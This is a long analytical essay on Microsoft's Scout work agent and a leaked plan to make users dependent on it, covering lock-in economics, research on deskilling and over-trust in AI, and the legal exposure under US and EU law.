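Switching costs affect how companies set prices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of markets where incompatible products make it costly for customers to change supplier. A supplier can raise prices further before locked-in customers leave. Companies foresee this, so they compete for new customers with low prices and introductory offers, expecting to earn the money back later.

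Suppose two companies sell equally good agents that each cost $30 a month to run. A customer of one would have to spend $600 to switch and expects to need an agent for another 30 months. If the rival charges $30 a month, her supplier can charge almost $50 before switching saves her money, and so collect nearly $600 extra from her over the period. Both companies know this when she is choosing her first agent, so each has reason to offer her up to $600 in discounts, ignoring interest. If they compete hard enough, these discounts will offset what she overpays later.

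Lock-in doesn't always leave customers worse off. Farrell and Klemperer write that competition to win customers before they are locked in can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But it protects only customers who think about the later price when they sign up. It also works badly if one person gets the early discount and another pays the later bill, which could easily happen in an office.

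The planning document's three phases follow a similar order, with daily dependence first and, according to 404 Media, new features later. But in the economists' second stage the price rises, and the published text contains no pricing plan. A company might also want many early users for reasons unrelated to price, such as finding faults or attracting developers.

The launch doesn't fit the pattern very well either, because customers needed paid licences from the first day. LeMagIT's *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft was keeping a base price per user and extending usage-based billing to the new Copilot features. That lets Microsoft earn more from settled users, but Scout's users had been paying by usage since June. A price rise for existing customers while new ones still got discounts would be better evidence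 of the two-stage strategy. It is too early to look for that with Autopilot, which began to reach Frontier customers only in November.

### What 20 skills cost to rebuild

A finance clerk has built 20 skills in Scout. A rival agent would be worth $20 a month more to her employer, after allowing for any difference in price. If she has to rebuild every skill, each takes half an hour, and an hour of her time costs $60, the move costs:

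20 × 0.5 hours × $60 = $600

At a gain of $20 a month, the better agent takes 30 months to recover the $600 cost of switching. If the company expects to replace whichever agent it chooses within two years, it would gain at most $480, so it should keep Scout even though the rival is better. The company is locked in even without a contract or secret file format.

The half-hour is the least certain of these assumptions. If the clerk can copy the text files and needs only ten minutes to test each skill, the move costs $200 and pays for itself in ten months. If each skill relies on Work IQ and takes two hours to rework, the move costs $2,400 and takes ten years to pay for itself. The rival is equally good in all of these cases, and most of the difference comes from how portable the skills are.

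Waiting can make the move less attractive. For a clerk considering an agent that is $20 a month better, each new skill adds half an hour of work, or $30, to the cost of leaving, and the move takes six weeks longer to pay off. If she adds two skills a month, her switching cost rises by $60 a month.

The cost doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of employees. A company would spend $300,000 if 500 people each rebuilt 20 different skills, but if they all use the same 20, one person can rebuild the set for everyone and avoid most of that cost. An employer with a shared library of skills can therefore switch agents more easily than one where each employee has built her own.

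### The employer buys and the employee uses

In the clerk's case, the employer pays for both the agent and the hours she spends rebuilding her skills. But an employer and an employee can easily disagree about whether to switch, and one can be locked in when the other isn't.

An insurance company with 2,000 scheduled jobs running in Scout and a security team that knows only Microsoft's management tools might need a year to leave Scout. A claims handler there who uses it only to book meeting rooms could stop tomorrow without much trouble.

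The owner of a small building firm might pay for five users and be able to cancel easily, since four of them barely open the app. But the fifth has built her whole week around it. If the owner cancels to save money, that employee has to rebuild her routines or go back to doing the work by hand, with no say in the decision.

The clerk and her employer can also weigh a switch differently. A manager who expects the clerk to rebuild her skills on top of her normal work may ignore those ten hours and switch too readily. If the better agent mainly spares the clerk tedious work, her employer may be too reluctant to switch, because it would have to pay for the move and might not care about the improvement.

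If the clerk changes jobs, she loses both her skill files, which are on the company's laptop, and the agent's memories, which are in her OneDrive account within the company's part of Microsoft's cloud. Even a perfect export function might not help her, because the files could contain customers' names and prices that she has no right to take. She keeps what she has learned about writing good instructions, which is useful with any agent.

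### What "choice and control" means at work

In its statement to Simons, Microsoft promised "people" choice and control without distinguishing employees from employers. According to Microsoft's launch post, the agent acts within permissions and policies that "you and your organization set", but employees and employers don't have equal power in most workplaces.

The employee has real control over the agent's daily work. She can approve or refuse actions, switch off whole groups of tools, and delete memories. The employer controls whether she has the agent at all. Administrators can block its installation or restrict it for particular users, forbid the modes that skip approval, and decide which models she may choose. When Microsoft announced new features for Agent 365 in November, it offered "more visibility and control" and said the features were for "IT, security, and business leaders".

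Employers have good reasons to control a work agent. They are partly responsible for an agent with access to customer records, and few people would want every clerk to set her own security policy. But this means Microsoft could keep its promise to give employers control while leaving clerks very little choice about depending on Scout.

To have a meaningful choice, she would need to be able to do a task without the agent and not be penalised for taking longer. It would also help if the company gave her some notice before withdrawing the agent, and if she had a copy of her routines that she or a colleague could follow by hand. Microsoft can supply the copy, but the rest is up to her employer.

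### Subscriptions and attention

Battelle thinks Microsoft is an unlikely company to accuse of addicting people. He cites its small advertising business and "the worst track record of creating addictive consumer applications" among the big technology companies, joking that LinkedIn may be an exception. He also thinks Nadella was wise to reject the idea early, before social media's business models shaped AI products.

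This is a good argument against the theory that Microsoft wants to maximise screen time, but a much weaker one against a charge of lock-in. Microsoft's record with consumer apps is weak evidence about its record with office software, which companies renew every year whether or not anyone enjoys it. A subscription seller gains from dependence because customers who can't easily leave are more likely to renew and will accept a higher price.

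The Miami Herald accepts that lock-in is normal for large business software, but asks whether Scout's developers saw reliance as a benefit to customers or to Microsoft. Kotaku has no doubt that it benefits Microsoft, and points to sudden, steep price increases for programmers who use tools such as Claude and Copilot. Those increases are consistent with a plan to hook people and then charge them more, but also with companies no longer wanting to absorb the high cost of running models.

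Usage-based billing brings Microsoft's interests a little closer to those of an advertising company. Chris Regan, who runs a company that resells Microsoft products, told Millward that some unexpected users of AI agents reach their spending limit a week into the month and keep asking for more. They may find the agents extremely useful, or they may be spending their company's money carelessly. Most of Regan's customers stay within what their licences include.

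But a usage bill also shows an employer the cost every month, and the employer can set a cap or move a few tasks to another agent without cancelling everything. Microsoft sells tools for setting such caps. Its automatic model selection is also supposed to reduce spending on simple jobs, which suggests that raising bills isn't Microsoft's only aim.

Microsoft may also have a defensive motive. In *‘Agents are very harsh customers’*, Bishop (2026) reports that Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna predicts most business software will end up running behind agents, with less pricing power and customer loyalty. If he is right, a company whose agent deals with the user has a better chance of keeping that loyalty, while Word and Outlook could become interchangeable services behind another company's agent. Microsoft would then want people to rely on its own agent even if the agent made little money.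 Lamanna was speaking about the industry in general, and nothing connects his prediction to the planning document.

### Open source as a way out

Scout can lock users in even though it relies on OpenClaw, which anyone can run for free. Someone who moved to plain OpenClaw would lose Work IQ and the security controls that Microsoft adds. Scout's reliance on OpenClaw limits what Microsoft can charge, though, because other companies can build competing products on the same code.

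Moving to OpenClaw is also least practical for the people the planning document had in mind. A programmer could copy her agent's skills into OpenClaw in an afternoon, if her employer allowed it, but a payroll officer who doesn't use a terminal would have to wait for another company to turn the code into a product she could use.

### Useful or hard to leave

The strongest defence of phase one is that people come to depend on good tools. A clerk who hands her invoices to Scout because it handles them well has gained something, and she would have good reason to depend on any agent that did the job equally well. On this view, the skills were meant to make ClawPilot useful, and dependence would follow.

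That could explain why the clerk stays today. Her switching cost starts to matter when the price goes up or a better agent appears, and by then she may no longer be staying for the quality that attracted her. The same skill saves her time and later discourages her from leaving, so counting skills can't separate the two effects. Asking whether she would stay if she had no switching cost would be more informative.

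Microsoft could have made Scout harder to leave. In June it stored custom skills in text files that people can open and copy, rather than in a secret format on its own servers. It also allows companies to manage other suppliers' agents in Agent 365. But it built a way to import automations and described no way to export them. If customers stay because the agent is useful, Microsoft would lose few of them by adding an export for automations and a simple download for memories.

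## What reliance on AI does to people at work

Relying on Scout might leave people worse off even if they could stop using it without losing any files. A manager who lets the agent plan her weeks may get worse at planning them. A trainee who lets it chase late invoices may not learn to do it himself. Either may also pass on Scout's mistakes because they no longer read its work closely.

No published trial appears to have followed office workers who use an agent that acts unprompted. The closest evidence concerns doctors, programmers and chatbot users, and some of it is more relevant to Scout than the rest.

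### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a working skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on four Polish centres that had introduced it. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before and after it arrived. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

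A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes over the same period, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

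A longer Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end, with three doctors improving and three getting worse. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and their results afterwards were not significantly different from those at the start.

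Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. A skill might weaken while help is available and recover once it is gone. If so, people who gave up Scout permanently would regain their skills, but people who still relied on it would have weakened skills when it failed.

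The two results may also differ less than they appear to. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24%. A modest decline would fit both results, although the studies measured slightly different things.

### Never learning it

The evidence on learning is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The chatbot group also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could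 easily be due to chance.

Because the draw decided who got the chatbot, better programmers were equally likely to be in either group. The gap in scores is therefore good evidence that the chatbot reduced learning. Neither a survey nor the Polish comparison could establish that AI had this effect. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

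Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
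| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. Still, people who handed everything over to the AI scored far lower than those who asked about concepts, and saved only a few minutes.

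The trial lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it can't show what they would have known after a year in the job. Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic, expect the loss to be larger with agents, because composing a question makes people think about the task. Scout's scheduled jobs run without any questions once someone has set them up. Nobody has tested this prediction in an office. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such a test is hard because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and companies' usage data, which covers huge numbers of people, doesn't record what they learn.

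### Accepting work without checking it

Six of the seven researchers behind the best-known survey on this subject worked at Microsoft. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task.

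The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and someone who skipped a check may not remember skipping it. It also can't show that trust in AI causes carelessness, because people may sensibly trust AI most with easy tasks that need little thought.

Experiments can avoid both problems by planting errors and counting how many people catch them. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three such experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender" (summarised in Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. In the third experiment, half the participants got a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether their answers were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable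 to cognitive surrender* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected bad advice from 20% to 42%.

The study closest to Scout appeared in October. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

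Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and under six on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. If that holds for other kinds of work, people need the underlying skill to check an agent's work, and experience with agents doesn't replace it. An employee who never learned to do a budget would then struggle to notice that Scout had got one wrong.

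This agent worked only on request, and its users had nothing to do but supervise it. Scout's users would be checking its work between meetings, and might forget that it had done any.

### The time people save

The best evidence of benefits also comes from Microsoft. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms were assigned a licence. The firms were supposed to keep to this assignment for six months, but some workers in the other half got licences anyway. Workers assigned a licence, including those who hardly used Copilot, spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the other half. For those who became regular users because of the licence, meaning they used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%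 of their time on email. These regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time.

This is a real benefit, and the trial is far larger and longer than any of the experiments on harm. But time in meetings didn't change, and people didn't write noticeably more documents. The researchers, three of whom worked at Microsoft, used activity logs and couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so the trial shows that people spent less time on email, but not whether their replies were as good.

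*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that regular users of Copilot spent 18% less time reading email, while people with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as those without it. The paper interprets this as a sign of effective triage rather than inattention. That is plausible, but the number of replies would also stay the same if people answered trivial messages and overlooked important ones.

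Few people in the large trial can have depended on Copilot the way Shahine and Werner planned. Only 1.6% of licence holders used it every week, and 10% never used it at all. Large time savings evidently don't require everyone to use an assistant daily. Scout might save more time because it works unattended, but no comparable trial of it exists.

### Scheduling, email, meetings and stalled decisions

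Scheduling is the easiest task to hand over to Scout. People learn little from finding an hour that suits five colleagues in three time zones, and if Scout gets it wrong, someone will soon complain. An employee who went back to scheduling by hand could still do it, though she would be slow and irritated.

Scheduling gets harder when there isn't time for every meeting. Microsoft describes an agent that detects an overbooked calendar and proposes changes before the week begins. But choosing which meeting to drop may depend on knowing that a quiet client is about to leave, or that a new colleague needs encouragement. A manager could let Scout find open slots and decide herself which meetings to drop.

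**Inbox triage** carries more risk because the mistakes are hard to see. If Scout ranks an important message too low, the manager won't know she missed it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that people who get used to an agent's priorities may stop reviewing them. The paper didn't test this claim, but the claim fits the results of the experiments with planted errors.

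How much people need the practice of reading their own email depends on their experience. A sales director who has known her customers for ten years loses nothing by letting Scout sort the newsletters. For someone in his first month, reading mail that doesn't need an answer is part of the training, because he learns from it which suppliers are always late and which departments don't get along.

People may also be most careful about the wrong things. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw and rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting. They averaged 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor, but 2.40 for picking out the final version of an assignment to hand in, though a mistake there could have hurt their grade. Their preference was reasonable in one way, because they couldn't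 take back an email but could still look at the file before submitting it. However, that only helps people who do look. Scout's approval prompts guard against unwanted emails, but no prompt appears when Scout ranks a message too low.

The effect of delegating **meeting preparation** to Scout depends on the meeting. A list of open items is enough for a weekly catch-up, and few people would become worse at their jobs for not compiling it. Before a price negotiation, though, a manager works out what the supplier really cares about by reading the whole thread, and a brief listing the last three offers may not tell her that. She could have Scout gather the documents and then question it about them, as the two best-scoring programmers did with their code, but two people are too few to show that this works.

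Leaving Scout to spot stalled decisions may do the least damage to existing skills, because most people aren't good at it to begin with. Hardly anyone rereads last month's Teams threads to see what never got settled. Knowing why a decision stalled takes judgement. Everyone may have forgotten about it, or the finance director may be holding it back until a resignation becomes public. Microsoft says the agent can draft "a targeted follow-up", which would be helpful in the first case and embarrassing in the second. A user who no longer knows her colleagues well enough to tell the difference shouldn't let Scout send it.

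The feature could also make people less alert. A project manager who takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing has stalled may stop asking around, even though Scout will only detect decisions that people discuss in writing.

### When Scout is unavailable or wrong

If all of Microsoft 365 goes down, an employee's skills hardly matter, because she also loses her mail and calendar. If only Scout stops, she has to do its work herself, possibly for the first time in months. Lee and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people unprepared for the exceptions they still have to handle.

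Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a sudden loss of this kind. They gave people fraction problems, let some of them use a chatbot that knew the answers, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the chatbot could help weak students avoid exclusion. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank, with 71% solved by people who had lost the chatbot and 77% by those who had never had it. The people who had lost the chatbot also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

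The drop was largest among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as those without a chatbot. As in the programming trial, people chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The participants were also online volunteers who lost nothing by giving up, unlike a payroll clerk with 200 people waiting to be paid. The second experiment does establish that a small effect can appear within about 15 minutes. It is unknown whether months of use would make it larger or people would recover after a morning's practice.

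Unlike an outage, an agent's failure often gives people no sign that they need to take over. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on OpenClaw users' own accounts, includes a complaint that the software had switched to a different model, with "no error, just the wrong model answering".

Obvious failures make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only one of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. These samples are small, but a single good result may be enough to make people relax.

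Feedback may help more. Participants in the same study fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after researchers showed them their results, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Scout's users won't normally get feedback on the messages it told them they could ignore, but they could check a sample themselves. If Scout is wrong about one in 50 of the messages it sets aside, a manager who reads ten of those messages, picked at random, every Friday has an 18% chance of finding a mistake in any given week and a 91% chance of finding at least one within 12 weeks. If that takes her ten minutes a week, she keeps nearly all of the 3.6 hours that regular Copilot users saved.

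## Whether the law forbids designing for addiction

Microsoft does not appear to have broken any law on addictive design by releasing Scout. Most of the relevant rules in the United States and the European Union protect children or consumers, while Scout's users are adults whose employers chose it for them. Nobody has reported an injury either. If those facts changed, the planning document could matter in court, because it records what the people in charge of Scout wanted.

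### What a written aim can prove

Suppose a ladder breaks and its owner sues the manufacturer, claiming to have been hurt in a fall. If an internal memo shows that the engineers expected the rungs to crack, the company can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If it shows that they wanted the rungs to crack so that people would buy more ladders, a jury may also want to punish the company. But neither memo would prove that a cracked rung caused the fall or that the owner was hurt.

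A claimant could use the phrase "make people addicted" in much the same way. US federal courts generally allow employees' statements about their own work to be used against their employer, so Shahine and Werner's text would probably be admissible. The claimant would need the document itself, because 404 Media's article is only a second-hand account. She could demand it from Microsoft, along with drafts and related emails, which might show what phases two and three involved.

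Microsoft would presumably answer that "addicted" was slang, and the instruction to build skills and tools would support that. The company would have more trouble blaming the AI that helped write the plan, because the document includes a note that a human verified every sentence.

Whether the team's aim was also Microsoft's would matter most if a claimant asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. In California, she would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a company, she would also have to tie that conduct to an officer, a director or a "managing agent", roughly someone with authority to set company policy. Shahine might qualify as the corporate vice president who ran Scout, but neither his title alone nor Nadella's later message would settle the question.

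### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, in the main test of such claims so far, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She testified that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Her lawyers accused the companies of negligence and said endless feeds, autoplay and notifications were meant to hook young users.

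They focused on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields technology companies from liability for what their users post. Jurors had to ignore the content of the videos and posts that Kaley saw.

Her lawyers also only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that social media was the only or main cause of her problems. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

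The jury sided with Kaley, finding that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and failed to warn of this adequately. Jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it. They also found malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the rest.

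The verdict may be overturned. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, after the trial judge refused in June to order a new trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Their lawyers questioned throughout the trial whether the case intruded on Section 230's protection, so they will probably raise that on appeal. TikTok and Snap, the other two defendants, settled before the trial. The verdict may influence the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending, but it doesn't bind other juries.

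A clerk suing Microsoft over Scout would have unusually direct evidence of what the developers wanted, but very little else to support her case. The jury's findings about danger concerned minors, and the clerk is an adult. Kaley's claim was about her mental health, whereas the clerk's complaint might be that she can no longer prepare a budget by herself. That loss is real, but US courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses. She would also have to show that Scout's design, rather than her employer's decision to stop training people, was a substantial factor in the loss.

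Her case would be much stronger if she had a documented illness and Microsoft had seen signs that Scout was making users ill. Section 230 might also protect Microsoft less than it protects Meta, because an AI model writes Scout's messages, though the courts have not settled how the law applies to AI-generated text.

### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act does not ban addictive design outright, but it requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do either. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss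 and wanted the company to change the app's basic design.

The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app. Shahine had cited a similar measure, daily usage, as evidence that ClawPilot was succeeding. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because opening a work tool each morning is different from opening TikTok late at night. But a regulator could still treat a company's success figures as a warning sign of compulsive use.

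Investigators based their preliminary view partly on TikTok's internal data and documents. On 6 November they made a further preliminary finding about recommendations that lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. A company's own record of a risk can therefore help a regulator make its case if the company did too little about that risk.

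Neither finding is final, and TikTok can respond to both. It said in February that it would contest the one on addictive design (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

These duties don't apply to Scout. They cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An online platform is a service that spreads its users' material to the public, but Scout works on a company's private mail and files. A public store where users shared skills might count as a platform, but the duties would apply only if it also had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

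### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering Scout because it protects workers as well as consumers. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. A system breaks the rule only if it meets every condition in the table.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Does Scout meet it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
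| Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, wherever Microsoft supplies it to EU customers | Keeping it out of the EU |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | No sign of this | Withholding urgent news until the user tries to close the app |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful | Instructions to hide from users how hard it would be to leave |
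| People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No evidence | Tests showing that informed users would have refused |
| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | No documented case | Illness or serious financial loss among users |

The planning document is most relevant to the third condition, since a manipulative aim can satisfy it. But the aim described in the published instructions is to make people depend on skills and tools, and a clerk can rationally decide to depend on something that files her expenses. The phrase "make people addicted" doesn't identify a manipulative technique, so a case would probably fail on the second condition even if a regulator took the phrase literally.

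Scout's experimental status would give Microsoft less protection. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which might cover some of the work on ClawPilot. The exemption would be harder to apply to software that Microsoft supplied to paying customers in June, even if they had chosen to join an early-access programme.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) noted that EU law still had no official definition of addictive design in August 2025. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term now appears for the first time in the EU in the operative provisions of legislative proposals. The two proposals are the KIDS Act, which is about children's safety online, and the Digital Fairness Act, a wider consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026.

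The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be expected to encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 17 mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. An internal plan could help prove what a feature was designed for, but a regulator could act without one if the effect was foreseeable.

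The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a clarification of existing law. Under the proposal, companies could break the rules by manipulating people into staying, even if nobody bought anything.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticizes the off switch, comparing it to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through a series of tedious choices. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt their business models. Among people who answered the Commission's consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to be able to opt in.

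The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law entered into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Even if the Act were already in force, it would mostly not apply to Scout, because it covers dealings between businesses and consumers. EU law defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so a clerk filing expenses for her employer is not acting as a consumer. Microsoft's statement to Simons described Scout as a "personal agent for work". The Act could apply if Microsoft sold a version to households, such as the agent Shahine wanted for ordering food and rearranging family dinners.

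An off switch would do little about dependence, though, because the clerk's difficulties would begin when she stopped using Scout.

### US consumer protection law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, would struggle to show this for Scout because it has no documented injury and Microsoft could cite the hours that assistants save. Employers could also avoid the product by not enrolling, though an employee whose boss expects her to use it could avoid it less easily.

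A deception claim may be more promising, because the FTC would not have to prove that anyone was addicted. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. State laws contain similar rules. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about the safety of its platforms, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

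Microsoft has told the public that Scout is not about "encouraging dependency", but in the spring its developers planned to make people depend on it daily. A deception case could cite this discrepancy, but it is probably too small so far, because the plan came before the launch, "dependency" is vague, and customers could read about the leak in the same articles as the denial. Later documents would be far more damaging if they showed the team still pursuing dependence while Microsoft's sales staff promised the opposite.

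Having employers as customers would not necessarily rule out an FTC case, because the agency has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers.

State laws on companion chatbots are even less likely to apply. California and New York passed such laws in 2025 to protect people who turn to chatbots for company. Both laws include measures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's adds protections for minors. Both exclude various business or productivity tools, and Scout fits that description well.

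### Reactions to the leak

No regulator, legislator or claimant appears to have acted on the leak. Shareholders sued Microsoft in August over its leaders' claims about its AI business. The summary of the suit in Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* covers copyright and falling behind competitors, but does not mention Scout.

The leak appears in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. AI wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification in the monitor's entry, *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns*. A notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the views of the OECD or its members.

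The entry classifies the leak as a "hazard", something that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "incident", because the coverage contained no evidence that anyone had been harmed. That is sensible, but the summary above it goes too far in treating the plan as proof that Microsoft intentionally designed Scout to addict people by building it deeply into Microsoft 365. Phase one of the plan was about a standalone app. The entry also lists consumers as the people affected, although in June people could get Scout only through an employer.
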